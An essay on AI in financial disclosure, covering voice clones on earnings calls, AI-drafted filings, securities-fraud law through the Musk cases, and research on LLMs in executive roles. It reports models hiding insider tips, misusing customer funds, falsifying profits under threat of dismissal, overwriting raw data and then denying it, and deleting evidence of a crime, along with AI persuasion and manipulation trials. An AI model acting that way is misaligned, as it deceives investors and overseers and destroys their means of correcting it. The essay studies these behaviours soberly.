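It was a good question, because the only benefits Sidhu could cite so far were savings. Staff had built more than 500 AI agents and custom chatbots, and AI had saved over 28,000 hours, equal to almost 15 full-time employees. That averages about 56 hours per agent, or less than a week and a half of one person's work. The agents may have saved even less, since Banking Dive links the 28,000 hours to AI-written software code. The agent count and the employee equivalent are both true, but the agent count makes the change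 at the bank sound much bigger.

The clone was also part of the sales pitch. The following Monday, the bank announced a larger partnership with OpenAI, which it hopes will cut the time to close a commercial loan from 30 to 45 days to about seven. In the same announcement, the bank promised to keep customer relationships "fully human", a promise that apparently doesn't cover shareholders.

### What the share price can show

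Shares in Customers Bancorp rose about 1.3% in after-hours trading when the results came out, according to ChartMill's *Customers Bancorp (NYSE:CUBI) Beats Q1 Estimates as New CEO Delivers Strong Earnings* (2026). They fell 4% on the day of the call, a loss of roughly $100 million in market value, and recovered on Monday.

Several things besides the clone could explain Friday's fall. Barchart (2026) attributed it to disappointing revenue, but its own figures show revenue 1% above forecasts. They also show adjusted operating income 18.5% below forecasts, which is a more plausible cause. Analysts on the call also asked about a loss on an apartment-development loan and an apparent slowdown at the bank's payments platform. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because US shares rose generally on Monday and the bank announced the OpenAI deal that day.

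Minute-by-minute prices would be more useful. The results were already public when Sidhu mentioned the clone, so a sudden move in the next minute or two would be hard to attribute to anything else. After that, the analysts' questions would also start to affect the price.

Some investors may barely have noticed the clone. MarketBeat's software-written summary attributes the opening remarks to Sidhu and mentions the clone in one sentence about halfway through. A fund that skipped the call and read a summary like this would have had little reason to think about who was speaking. A fund that used software to measure emotion in the chief executive's voice would have had a bigger problem, because it would have been measuring the clone's voice for most of the presentation.

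### Earlier clones and avatars

Moneywise's *Customers Bank CEO used his AI clone* pointed out that Sidhu was wrong to call his demonstration "a first in the history of public-company earnings calls". In May 2023 PlayStudios, a Las Vegas maker of mobile games, used AI to write its earnings-call script and deliver it in cloned voices, according to the company's announcement, PLAYSTUDIOS (2023).

PlayStudios also used its synthetic presentation to announce more important news. Through cloned voices, the company raised its revenue forecast for the year from $300–320 million to $305–325 million, and raised its forecast for adjusted profit. Using a clone of chief executive Andrew Pascal's voice, it told investors that it believed "our stock is underpriced and represents tremendous value". It disclosed that "this entire call was compiled using Generative AI" only after these statements, just before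 the questions. The real executives then took over, and none of the four analysts who asked questions mentioned the use of AI.

The transcript, PLAYSTUDIOS's *MYPS Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), gives the year's rise in the adjusted profit margin as 9.4 percentage points in Pascal's voice and, a few minutes later, as 9.3 in the finance chief's. This could be a rounding difference or a mistake in the script, and human executives make such mistakes too. But someone should have caught it before the synthetic voices read out both figures. At Arden, a difference of a tenth of a cent would decide whether the company met its forecast.

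In 2025 the payments company Klarna used an avatar of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, in a video about its first-quarter results. Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, used an avatar of himself for his company's earnings call the same year. Both avatars identified themselves as AI.

Analysts who know that a voice is synthetic can stop listening to it for signs of strain. At Customers Bancorp and PlayStudios, they found out only after the presentations, when they had already formed an impression that learning the truth may not have erased. In the experiments by Musolff and colleagues, people's estimates stayed slightly biased even after they learned that a story was about a different company. Nobody seems to have tested whether a confident synthetic voice has a similar lasting effect.

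The late disclosure probably made little difference to liability, which under US fraud law depends on who had ultimate authority over a statement. The European Union has rules on labelling synthetic voices, but the companies and their calls were American.

ViaVid's *AI-Generated Earnings Calls & Voice Cloning for Investor Relations* advertises a service that can clone an executive's voice from only three to five minutes of speech. If a figure changes at the last minute, staff can edit the text and generate new audio without calling the executive back to record it. This removes a check, because an executive who reads a script aloud has at least seen every sentence in it.

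### How much company text AI writes

AI drafting is much more common than voice cloning, though it gets less attention. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports that the chipmaker ON Semiconductor and the computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI to write first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit. ON Semiconductor's finance chief, Thad Trent, said his team was starting to ask AI for whole sections. The company has cut its reporting cycle from ten days to eight. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's finance chief, Marie Myers, considers AI "much better than humans" at combining data from different reports. Officers still have to certify the finished filings.

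CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention When AI Writes for AI* reports that nearly 60% of investor relations staff in a 2025 National Investor Relations Institute survey said they used AI in their work. The article puts AI's share of new company text in 2024 at no more than 4.5%. The figures could both be right, because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a rival's results uses AI but adds no AI-written text to the company's reports. Use may also have grown between 2024 and the survey.

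The 4.5% could easily be wrong, however. Detectors judge text by its style, and company reports are a hard case because people were writing them in smooth, repetitive prose long before chatbots existed. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written sentences and also flags 3% of human ones by mistake. If it flags 4.5% of all sentences, the true AI share is:

(0.045 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 1.9%

If the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human sentences, the same reading implies a true share of about 4.4%. Raising that error rate to 3% cuts the estimate by more than half.

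Researchers can estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on old documents. Companies had no chatbots to write their scripts in 2015, so almost anything a detector flags in that year's earnings calls must be a mistake. The method assumes that human writing hasn't changed since then, but it may have if people who read a lot of AI prose have begun to imitate it.

Detectors can also miss a lot of AI-drafted text. An executive who rewrites half of each sentence in an AI draft may remove the signs used to detect it but keep the draft's topics and their order. The selection and order of topics may matter more to investors than whether a person or a machine chose the wording.

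### Better-informed markets, or emptier reports

*More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, used language models to estimate how much of each call AI had written. AI-written language was more positive and more sophisticated than executives' own. Calls with more of it were associated with smaller errors in analysts' forecasts, narrower bid-ask spreads and stronger share-price responses to the results, even though Matera found that analysts overreact to optimism. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which traders can buy and sell a share, and it tends to widen when they fear that someone else knows more than they do.

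Analysts made smaller errors, which suggests they were not misled, although a stronger response alone could be a sign of overreaction. The benefits were greatest at companies whose chief executives normally spoke unclearly or in an inconsistent tone, which makes sense if AI was mainly used for editing.

Managers with stronger incentives to distort investors' views used less AI-written text. *More Than Human* treats this as evidence that AI isn't helping managers mislead. That may be right, but a manager with something to hide would probably edit an AI draft especially carefully, and the detector might then classify the result as human-written.

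Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences from the sections of US company reports that list risks to the business, covering 2019 to 2024. AI-generated sentences became 38% more common after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Sections that relied more on AI were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive and less specific to the company.

Investors reacted less to these reports. Trading volumes were lower, and prices moved less and took longer to reflect new information in the minutes after release. Esade suggests that standard phrases make new information harder to spot, or that investors have come to expect little from such sections and no longer read them closely.

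The 38% is a relative increase in flagged sentences, not the share written by AI. If the detector flagged 5% of sentences before ChatGPT, nearly all of them by mistake, it flagged 6.9% afterwards, and only the extra 1.9 points would reflect AI. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A company with no new risks has little to write about and may leave the writing to a chatbot. Its report would be repetitive, and investors would ignore it, even if a person had written it.

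Both studies could still be right, because AI can make a text easier to understand while removing some of what made it worth reading. Suppose a document contains ten facts that are specific to the company, and investors take in 60% of them. If AI makes the wording clearer, they might take in 80%:

Human draft: 10 × 0.6 = 6 facts

AI draft that keeps all ten: 10 × 0.8 = 8 facts

AI draft that drops four: 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 facts

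I made up these numbers, but they fit the two kinds of text.

The script for an earnings call mostly explains figures that investors already have from the results, so clearer wording helps and less information can be lost. A risk section has no such figures to accompany it, so if the draft leaves out that a company depends on one ageing factory, readers may have no other way to find out.

Esade also found that private investors traded more after reports with heavier AI use, but found no clear decline in how efficiently the market priced the shares overall. Professionals can get missing information from other sources. Private investors are more likely to rely on the polished report, so they could be worse off even if the market is better informed on average.

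CommPRO's article describes a smaller study of what attracts private investors' attention, covering 36 annual reports from four large US companies. Google searches and Reddit discussion about a company increased when its report used less negative and less uncertain language than usual. Readability made no difference. Four companies are too few to support firm conclusions, and a company may sound less negative because it had a good year.

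### From drafting to deciding

In these studies, people decided what to tell investors and used AI to help them say it. They also chose whether to use AI at all, which can make the tool look better than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 companies have honest managers and 20 have managers who are tempted to mislead. If 30% of the honest managers and 10% of the tempted ones use AI, then 24 of the 26 AI-written calls (92%) come from honest managers, compared with 56 of the other 74 (76%). AI-written calls would be more trustworthy on average even if AI had no effect on anyone's honesty.

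*More Than Human* tries to address this with instrumental variables, a method that looks for something that changes how much companies use AI but has no other connection to how informative their calls are. It concludes that AI does make calls more informative. Even if that is correct, the result applies to managers who use more AI to word their scripts, and it can't be extended to a company like Arden, where the AI chooses the message and the board has told it to support the share price.

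The finding about managers' incentives is even less reassuring in Arden's case. A human manager who wants to mislead investors may avoid AI because it makes misleading them harder, or because a chatbot's records could later become evidence. Arden's AI writes everything, so it has no such choice. Its response to the board's instruction is what matters, and studies of managers' habits can't measure that.

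The cloned voices at Customers Bancorp and PlayStudios leave a similar gap, because people took over at both companies when the questions began. Arden's AI would itself have to answer an analyst who asked whether higher prices were driving customers away. It could admit that the figures fit that explanation, or repeat that builders want better tools.

Still, an AI asked only to draft a report can end up deciding what goes in it. Presumably nobody told the AI that wrote Esade's risk sections to leave out the details that made each company different, and editing may not restore them. A finance chief who writes about Arden's sales from scratch has to ask why customers bought fewer tools, but one who edits a draft can confirm that every sentence is true without noticing that the draft gives only one of the two explanations.

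## Language models in the role of finance chief and persuader

Researchers can test how an AI responds to a board's instruction by giving an LLM a senior job at an invented company and a reason to mislead people. Other researchers study how well LLMs persuade by having them talk to volunteers. Willingness to lie and persuasiveness are separate traits, so an AI executive that refuses to lie could still be very persuasive.

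### A biased figure that fools nobody

In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) asked people and LLMs to play a finance chief whose company has a policy of biased reporting. Investors know about the bias and correct for it. The finance chief has to decide whether to end the policy, but ending it may mislead investors for a while.

The managers in Stein's model are in a similar trap. If Arden always overstates its earnings by one cent a share, investors learn to subtract one cent. When a new finance chief reports the true 49 cents, they conclude that Arden earned 48. The honest report leaves them worse informed than the inflated one did, at least until they notice the change.

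The LLMs had a stronger preference for truthful reporting than the people did, and competing ethical considerations swayed them less. The LLMs also responded more consistently to the institution's ethical guidance, while people became more indecisive under pressure from management.

An AI with this preference should be reluctant to cut Arden's warranty estimate or invent a contract with a hardware chain. It might not object to the one-sided explanation, because every statement in it is true and the only problem is the false impression it gives. The models in this study gave more weight to whether a figure was true than to whether it could mislead investors.

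The temptation to lie was also weak, because investors already corrected for the bias and the false figure gained the company little. Arden's extra $100,000, by contrast, would fool people.

Bertomeu and colleagues also found that people followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation. Without one, they tended to discount the advice and sometimes reacted against it. An AI adviser might therefore make a human finance chief more honest if it explained its advice.

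### Stronger temptations

LLMs have behaved much worse when dishonesty would help them reach a goal. In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. It received an insider tip, traded on it, and left the tip out when it reported the trade to its manager. The prompt never directly told it to lie, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out. Many later tests also give a model a job, a goal and a dishonest way to reach it.

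*Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) bases its scenario on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Each of 12 LLMs played the chief executive of a firm that trades seashells for customers, using their money. The firm's trading division can't repay a loan due the next day and asks for customers' money to cover it. In 500 runs per model, OpenAI's o1-preview misused the money 10% of the time and GPT-4o did so almost every time. Nine of the 12 models misused it in at least 75% of runs. In their reasoning, the models often treated the misuse as one more risk to weigh against the possible profit.

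The 12 models, all now old, were less likely to take the money if the prompt described the industry as regulated or the chief executive as averse to risk. Arden's board could therefore try adding a sentence about securities law to its instruction. It shouldn't rely on this, because Meta's Llama 3.1 8B still misused the money at least 60% of the time under the conditions that most favoured honesty.

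*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to Arden's situation, in which four LLMs each acted as a company's financial manager. The models read the raw accounts, calculated the year's profit and reported it to the board. The prompt said that consecutive losses would lead to the model's dismissal and that possibly nobody was fully monitoring its work. The company made money for two years, then lost money for three. Each model went through all five years five times.

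All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate. In the first year of losses, 7 of 20 reports showed a false profit. The number rose to 10 in the second year and 14 in the third. The models also overwrote the raw data 23 times, which destroyed the evidence. When the researchers later showed them proof, three of the four models denied changing anything.

Five runs per model is very few, and comparing profitable years with loss-making ones can't separate the effect of the threat of dismissal from that of the bad news itself. The models also deceived their own board, whereas Arden's board is itself asking for a higher share price.

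*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tests how an AI agent responds when its boss is the criminal. The agent monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud and plans to tell the authorities. The chief executive invites him to the basement, and the employee later writes that he is trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the agent that the problem is solved "permanently" and asks it to delete the employee's messages.

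The agents deleted messages in 105 of 160 runs, ten for each of 16 models. In 85 of those 105 runs, they clearly reasoned about the fraud or violence before covering it up. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, complied every time, while four never did. One of those four, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

Even a perfect score over ten runs isn't very strong evidence. A model that deletes the evidence in a quarter of runs would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score (0.75^10).

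### The same job with and without a temptation

Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, with a few exceptions. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them released in 2026, on 1,532 pairs of tasks from 28 professional fields. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts, files and tools, but one was routine and the other added a reason or an opportunity to deceive. For example, a manager might threaten to replace the agent if it missed a deadline, or a department might want to keep its original conclusion despite new evidence.

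The researchers counted false or misleading statements and actions, including hidden evidence. Another LLM did the scoring, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The highest rates came from long tasks in which new facts arrived and the agent had to correct its earlier records. These are some of the results for long tasks:

| Model | Routine version | Version with a temptation |
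|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Grok 4.5 appeared to be one of the most honest of the nine models on routine work, but it had the highest rate of deception when tempted. A company that tested its AI executive in a quiet quarter could therefore learn almost nothing about how it would behave after a missed forecast. Deception under temptation was also more common in financial, legal and medical tasks than in software tasks, where a program can check whether code works far more quickly than anyone can check a warranty estimate.

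*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no clear link between falling revenue and deception in a simulated market run by LLM agents. Agents whose revenue had fallen over three days had 0.85 times the odds of sending a misleading message, but the plausible range ran from 0.28 to 2.45. Falling revenue might therefore have cut the odds by about 70% or more than doubled them. It may also put less pressure on an agent than a threat of dismissal does.

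Some researchers are training agents to hold information back. This can be reasonable, since a buyer's agent shouldn't tell the seller the highest price its client would pay. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains models to disclose selectively on behalf of the person they represent, while still telling the truth. The training examples exclude cases where the law requires disclosure, and the paper says that testing those cases needs a separate set of examples. An agent trained this way could be very good at giving Arden's one-sided explanation, but nobody would know whether it could recognise a fact that Arden had to reveal.

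### How much a role-play can show

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* argues that the insider-trading experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 had any aim of its own to deceive, because the researchers gave it the role and the goal and it continued the story. This is a good objection to the claim that LLMs are naturally deceitful, but it matters less to Arden's investors. Arden's board also gives its AI a role and a goal, and investors would lose the same amount whether the AI had its own aims or was playing a part.

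Models may also notice that they are being tested, as Rivasseau acknowledges. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would at work, which would make it look too honest. But a model that takes the story of a bleeding whistleblower in a basement for fiction may delete the messages because no real person would suffer. Researchers can't tell which way the result is wrong without knowing how the model interpreted the scene.

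The percentages also depend on how researchers write the prompt. Biancotti and colleagues refined theirs over several rounds, and by changing the conditions they could make GPT-4o behave honestly almost every time or commit misconduct almost every time. A rate of 40% therefore applies to the scenario tested and doesn't estimate the chance that the same model would cheat at Arden.

Arden could get a more useful answer by extending the auditors' test of the warranty estimate to the board's instruction. It could run the system on past quarters with and without the instruction, and compare both the scripts and the estimates. The results would also record what the board knew about its system, which could matter to a court deciding what the company intended.

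### Talking people round

LLMs are already better than skilled people at persuading strangers in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes.

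Compared with a chat about something else, the AI moved people by about 14 points, while ordinary crowd workers moved them by 4.7. The best performers from a persuasion tournament reached 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3, even though they chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied its answers reached 9.7.

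The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a typical conversation also fell from about 37 to 12.

Arden's AI loses much of this advantage on an earnings call, where everyone hears the same voice at the speed of speech, but keeps it in written answers to investors. The AI wouldn't need to lie to fill those answers, because a company of Arden's size can choose the 37 most flattering facts from thousands of true ones about itself.

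Readers might not notice false claims. People were hardly more likely to say their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims was wrong. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

Changing someone's opinion about a policy is easier than getting their money, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations. They gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

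When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI also had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

Even a temporary effect could help a company that is about to sell new shares. Raising the probability of Arden's growth from 50% to 55% added $20 million to its market value. At that rate, a shift of 12.9 points would be worth about $52 million, and one of 1.9 points about $8 million. These amounts are far too high as predictions, because agreeing with a policy isn't the same as forecasting profits and most shareholders will never chat with Arden's AI.

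### Eight weeks of hints

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a chosen topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

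Eight weeks of hints moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure that combined three questions, the hints probably did have a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten users of the persuasive chatbot never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even users who did get a persuasive conversation moved less than a fifth as far as people in the open one. A typical hint had 54 words about the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users of the persuasive version also found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

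If a popular chatbot slipped praise for Arden's shares into conversations about savings, the result would probably resemble the eight weeks of hints. Arden's own AI is in a much better position to persuade investors because they write to it to discuss Arden, so it never has to wait for a chance to bring up the company.

Investors also know whom Arden's AI works for, but this may protect them less than it seems. People in the open conversation could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still did. A more pointed warning can help. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT became less persuasive on economic policy after people read a short message saying it was biased against their side. Arden's existing shareholders might not see its AI as biased against them, though, since they also want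 the share price to rise. The warning should work better on people deciding whether to buy.

### A trial with an investment decision

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a choice closer to an investor's. In its finance part, 3,309 people in the United States, Britain and India divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either read cards that favoured one fund or discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. Afterwards they could change their allocation.

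The researchers used two versions of the AI. They told one to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the manipulative AI, 62% after talking to the one told to be honest, and 35% after reading the cards. The difference between the two AIs could be due to chance, so an honest AI with a goal was about as good at changing people's minds as one allowed to manipulate them. If this applies to Arden, rules against false statements would do little to limit its AI's influence.

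The manipulative AI had a clearer advantage among people who already leaned towards its fund. It persuaded 49% of them to move much more of their money there, compared with 42% for the other version and 17% for the cards.

The cards were also one-sided, so the bias alone can't explain the gap between them and the AI. A conversation of at least five exchanges gave people more information than six short cards, and the AI could respond to each person's doubts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may also have helped people understand the technical details. Some people may have switched because of what they learned.

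People received a small bonus, $1 in the United States, which they could keep or invest in the fund they had just chosen. They believed any money they invested might double, stay the same or fall by half. After talking to either version of the AI, 60% to 62% invested some of the bonus, compared with 52% after the cards. This shows that the AI made people more willing to back whichever fund they had chosen. It doesn't show that they chose worse, because the researchers had invented both funds.

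Results from other subjects may not apply to investing. The same AI was much less effective when people chose between health supplements, and the results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. The evidence is mixed even on donations. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people considered AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated about the same amount whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody. Those chatbots were advisers, while Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed theirs to raise money. The instruction may matter more than how convincing the AI seems, and Arden's board has instructed its AI to support the share price.

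### From volunteers to shareholders

A fund manager with $50 million in Arden shares has far more reason to be careful than a volunteer with a $1 bonus. The manager can also take a week to decide, ask a colleague, and check a claim. One phone call to the hardware chain would expose the false contract. The manager would find it much harder to check why builders are paying more for Arden's tools, so persuasion that works on volunteers should carry over to fund managers better for explanations than for facts.

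Investors can also use AI to protect themselves. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that LLM advisers were better than people at recognising investment fraud and at resisting pressure from investors who wanted to go ahead. In the test, an investor might say that a friend had earned good returns on something similar, or that someone in finance thought the deal seemed reasonable. If a private investor thinks to consult such an adviser, it could help them after an encouraging conversation with Arden's AI.

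Opponents could also answer Arden's AI with their own. Only one side made its case in the persuasion trials, but shareholders can also hear from analysts, journalists and short sellers, and in Barron and Fries's game a good rival explanation made biased advisers less extreme. Opponents can respond to an earnings call because everyone can hear it, but a short seller can't reply to a private message to a pension fund. The AI can also write 294 words in under a second in private messages.

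## Tesla's "funding secured" tweet and the problem of intent

Investors could trade on Arden's false contract for hours or days before anyone called the hardware chain to check it. In August 2018, Tesla's investors had to decide just as quickly whether to believe a nine-word tweet from the carmaker's chief executive, Elon Musk. The SEC and a group of investors both sued him, with very different results.

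### Nine words on Twitter

At 12:48 p.m. New York time on 7 August, Musk told his 22 million Twitter followers: "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." Taking Tesla private would have meant removing it from the stock market and buying out shareholders who wanted to leave. Over the next three hours he added that investor support was "confirmed" and that the deal depended only on a shareholder vote.

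According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), the funding claim rested on a meeting of 30 to 45 minutes with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund a week before the tweet. By Musk's account, the fund's representative wanted to take Tesla private and would accept any reasonable terms. Nobody discussed a price or how much the fund would invest. Musk later set the price himself by adding 20% to the latest share price, which gave $419. He rounded this up to $420 because the number is associated with marijuana and he thought his girlfriend would find it funny. On the day of the meeting, the same premium would have given about $358. He assumed that the higher price made no difference to the fund, but didn't ask.

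Musk consulted nobody at Tesla before posting. Twelve minutes after the tweet, the company's head of investor relations texted Musk's chief of staff, "Was this text legit?" That evening, the investor relations head told analysts that there was a "firm offer". When one of them asked whether this meant a commitment letter or a verbal agreement, he said he didn't know, but assumed that since Tesla had gone public with it, "the offer is as firm as it gets". Arden's staff could easily make the same mistake and assume that the AI had checked the contract before announcing it.

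Tesla's shares were trading at $356.67 just before the tweet and closed at $379.57, a rise of 6.4%. If investors had been sure of the deal, the price should have gone close to $420. If the shares were worth $356.67 without a deal, the closing price implied that the chance of one was about:

(379.57 − 356.67) ÷ (420 − 356.67) ≈ 36%

This is a rough estimate, but it is lower than the 50% chance Musk privately gave the deal on 2 August. Investors didn't fully believe that funding was secured, though the tweet still seems to have raised the share price by almost $23. Musk abandoned the plan on 24 August, and the shares closed at about $319 on the next trading day.

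### The settlements

The SEC sued Musk for fraud in September and announced a settlement with him two days later (SEC, 2018). He and Tesla each paid $20 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and Musk had to step down as chairman for at least three years. The SEC separately charged Tesla over its disclosure controls, the procedures for checking and reporting important information. Tesla had told investors in 2013 to look for such information on Musk's Twitter account, but had no process for checking what he posted there.

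The settlement terms recorded by NYU Law also required Tesla to oversee "all of Elon Musk's communications regarding the Company". Under the court's judgment, Musk needed approval before publishing anything that could be material to shareholders. He posted a production forecast without approval in February 2019, and the SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt. Musk and the SEC then agreed on a list of topics that a securities lawyer had to approve in advance, including Tesla's finances, its production figures and possible mergers.

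Arden could give its AI a similar list and enforce it with something like Skyfall's policy engine. The engine would hold an announcement about a new contract until a lawyer had seen it, though the lawyer would still have to ask for the signed contract.

### False, reckless and not liable

Tesla investors sued Musk, the company and its directors over the same tweets. Judge Edward Chen ruled before trial that the statements were false and that Musk had made them recklessly, as The D&O Diary reported. Shearman & Sterling's *Northern District Of California Grants In Part Summary Judgment* dates the order to April 2022. Chen left the jury to decide whether the tweets were material and had caused investors' losses.

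After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find for the defendants (Liedtke, 2023, *Elon Musk is cleared of wrongdoing for tweeting he had 'funding secured'*). They had heard about the SEC's investigation but not its outcome, and Seward & Kissel reports that Chen told them not to guess what it was.

Chen upheld the verdict in June 2023, finding substantial evidence that the false tweets weren't material to investors' decisions (Moreno, 2023, *Tesla Investors Can't Reverse Verdict In Musk Tweet Suit*). The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *In re Tesla, Inc., Securities Litigation* (2024), agreed that a jury could reasonably have found them immaterial. It pointed to testimony about a "handshake deal" with the fund, and to a rise in Tesla's share price after Musk disclosed in a blog post on 13 August that he was still holding talks about the money. If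 the state of the funding had mattered much to investors, the post should have pushed the price down.

However, the price had already fallen back to around its pre-tweet level by the close that day. Investors' doubts may have reversed most of the tweet's effect on the price before Musk corrected his claim.

Musk was also actually considering a buyout, which was big news even without the funding. Arden could try a similar defence, since it had held real talks with the hardware chain, but talks are much weaker news than a signed deal.

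### The Twitter verdict

Musk did worse in another trial over his tweets. In April 2022 he agreed to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. On 13 May he tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" while he waited for evidence about fake accounts, and the share price fell sharply. He eventually bought the company at the agreed price, but some shareholders had sold for less in the meantime.

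In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found that this tweet and another on 17 May had misled investors, as The D&O Diary (2026) reported. The jury rejected the claim that Musk had run a wider scheme to defraud them. The investors' lawyer estimated that damages could reach about $2.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026).

In July, Judge Charles Breyer upheld the verdict on the 13 May tweet and set aside the verdict on the other tweet (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Post-Trial Motions*, 2026). On 23 November, Musk asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the remaining verdict, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026). He argues that nothing links the fall in Twitter's share price to anything false in his tweet.

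Fewer than 30 of the more than 7,000 securities class actions filed since 1995 have gone to trial, so two trials of one very unusual defendant are a poor basis for predicting Arden's chances. Breyer's order is still useful because it covers every part of an investor's claim.

### A false statement that matters

Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact, misleading half-truths and schemes to defraud, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. An investor who sues over a false statement must show that it was material, that the defendant had scienter, that the investor relied on it, and that it caused a loss. The SEC doesn't have to show reliance or loss.

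Suppose the hardware contract would bring Arden $20 million of after-tax profit a year for three years. At a 10% return, it would be worth:

20 ÷ 1.1 + 20 ÷ 1.1² + 20 ÷ 1.1³ ≈ $50 million

That is 50 cents a share. Arden's AI announces the contract on the earnings call, and the price rises from $20 to $20.50.

Proving that the statement was false should be easy. The safe harbour for forecasts wouldn't protect it, because the AI described a contract as already signed. In the Twitter case, the best evidence came from comparing Musk's tweet with what he did in private. One of his bankers testified that "we were never directed to put the deal on hold." In Arden's case, the company's files would contain no signed contract, and its factories would have no orders from the chain.

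Adding "we believe" to a statement wouldn't necessarily protect the speaker. Musk argued that any claim to have the right to pause the deal was just an opinion. Breyer answered that stating an opinion can break the law if the speaker doesn't believe it or if it implies false facts.

The main case on materiality is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which a company had denied merger talks that were under way. The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information. The materiality of an event that might never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Arden's contract would be worth 50 cents a share, so if the talks had a 20% chance of producing it, they were worth about 10 cents, but the AI presented the contract as certain. The contract would also raise Arden's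 annual profit by about a tenth, so a jury would probably consider it material.

### Reliance and loss

Most people who buy Arden shares that week won't have heard the call. *Basic* deals with this by presuming that the share price in an efficient market reflects all public information, including false information. Anyone who buys at that price therefore relies on the statement, even if they never heard it.

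The presumption covers only public statements. If the AI mentioned the contract in a private message to the growth fund, the fund would have to prove that it relied on the message.

Defendants can also defeat the presumption by showing that the statement didn't affect the price. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) describes a case against the battery maker Enovix, which had allegedly implied that factory equipment had passed tests that the company had skipped. The investors conceded that the statement hadn't raised the share price, but argued that it had kept the price from falling. When Enovix disclosed the skipped tests, its shares went up. They fell on three other days, after bad news about the production line as a whole, but the court ruled that this news didn't correct the original statement and refused to let the investors sue as a class.

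This could be a serious problem for Arden's investors. On the same call, Arden misses its forecast by a cent. If the false claim of a contract exactly offsets that disappointment, the price stays at $20. Six months later, Arden might report weak sales without ever admitting that there was no contract. The investors would have to prove that the lie kept the price up and that the weak sales revealed it.

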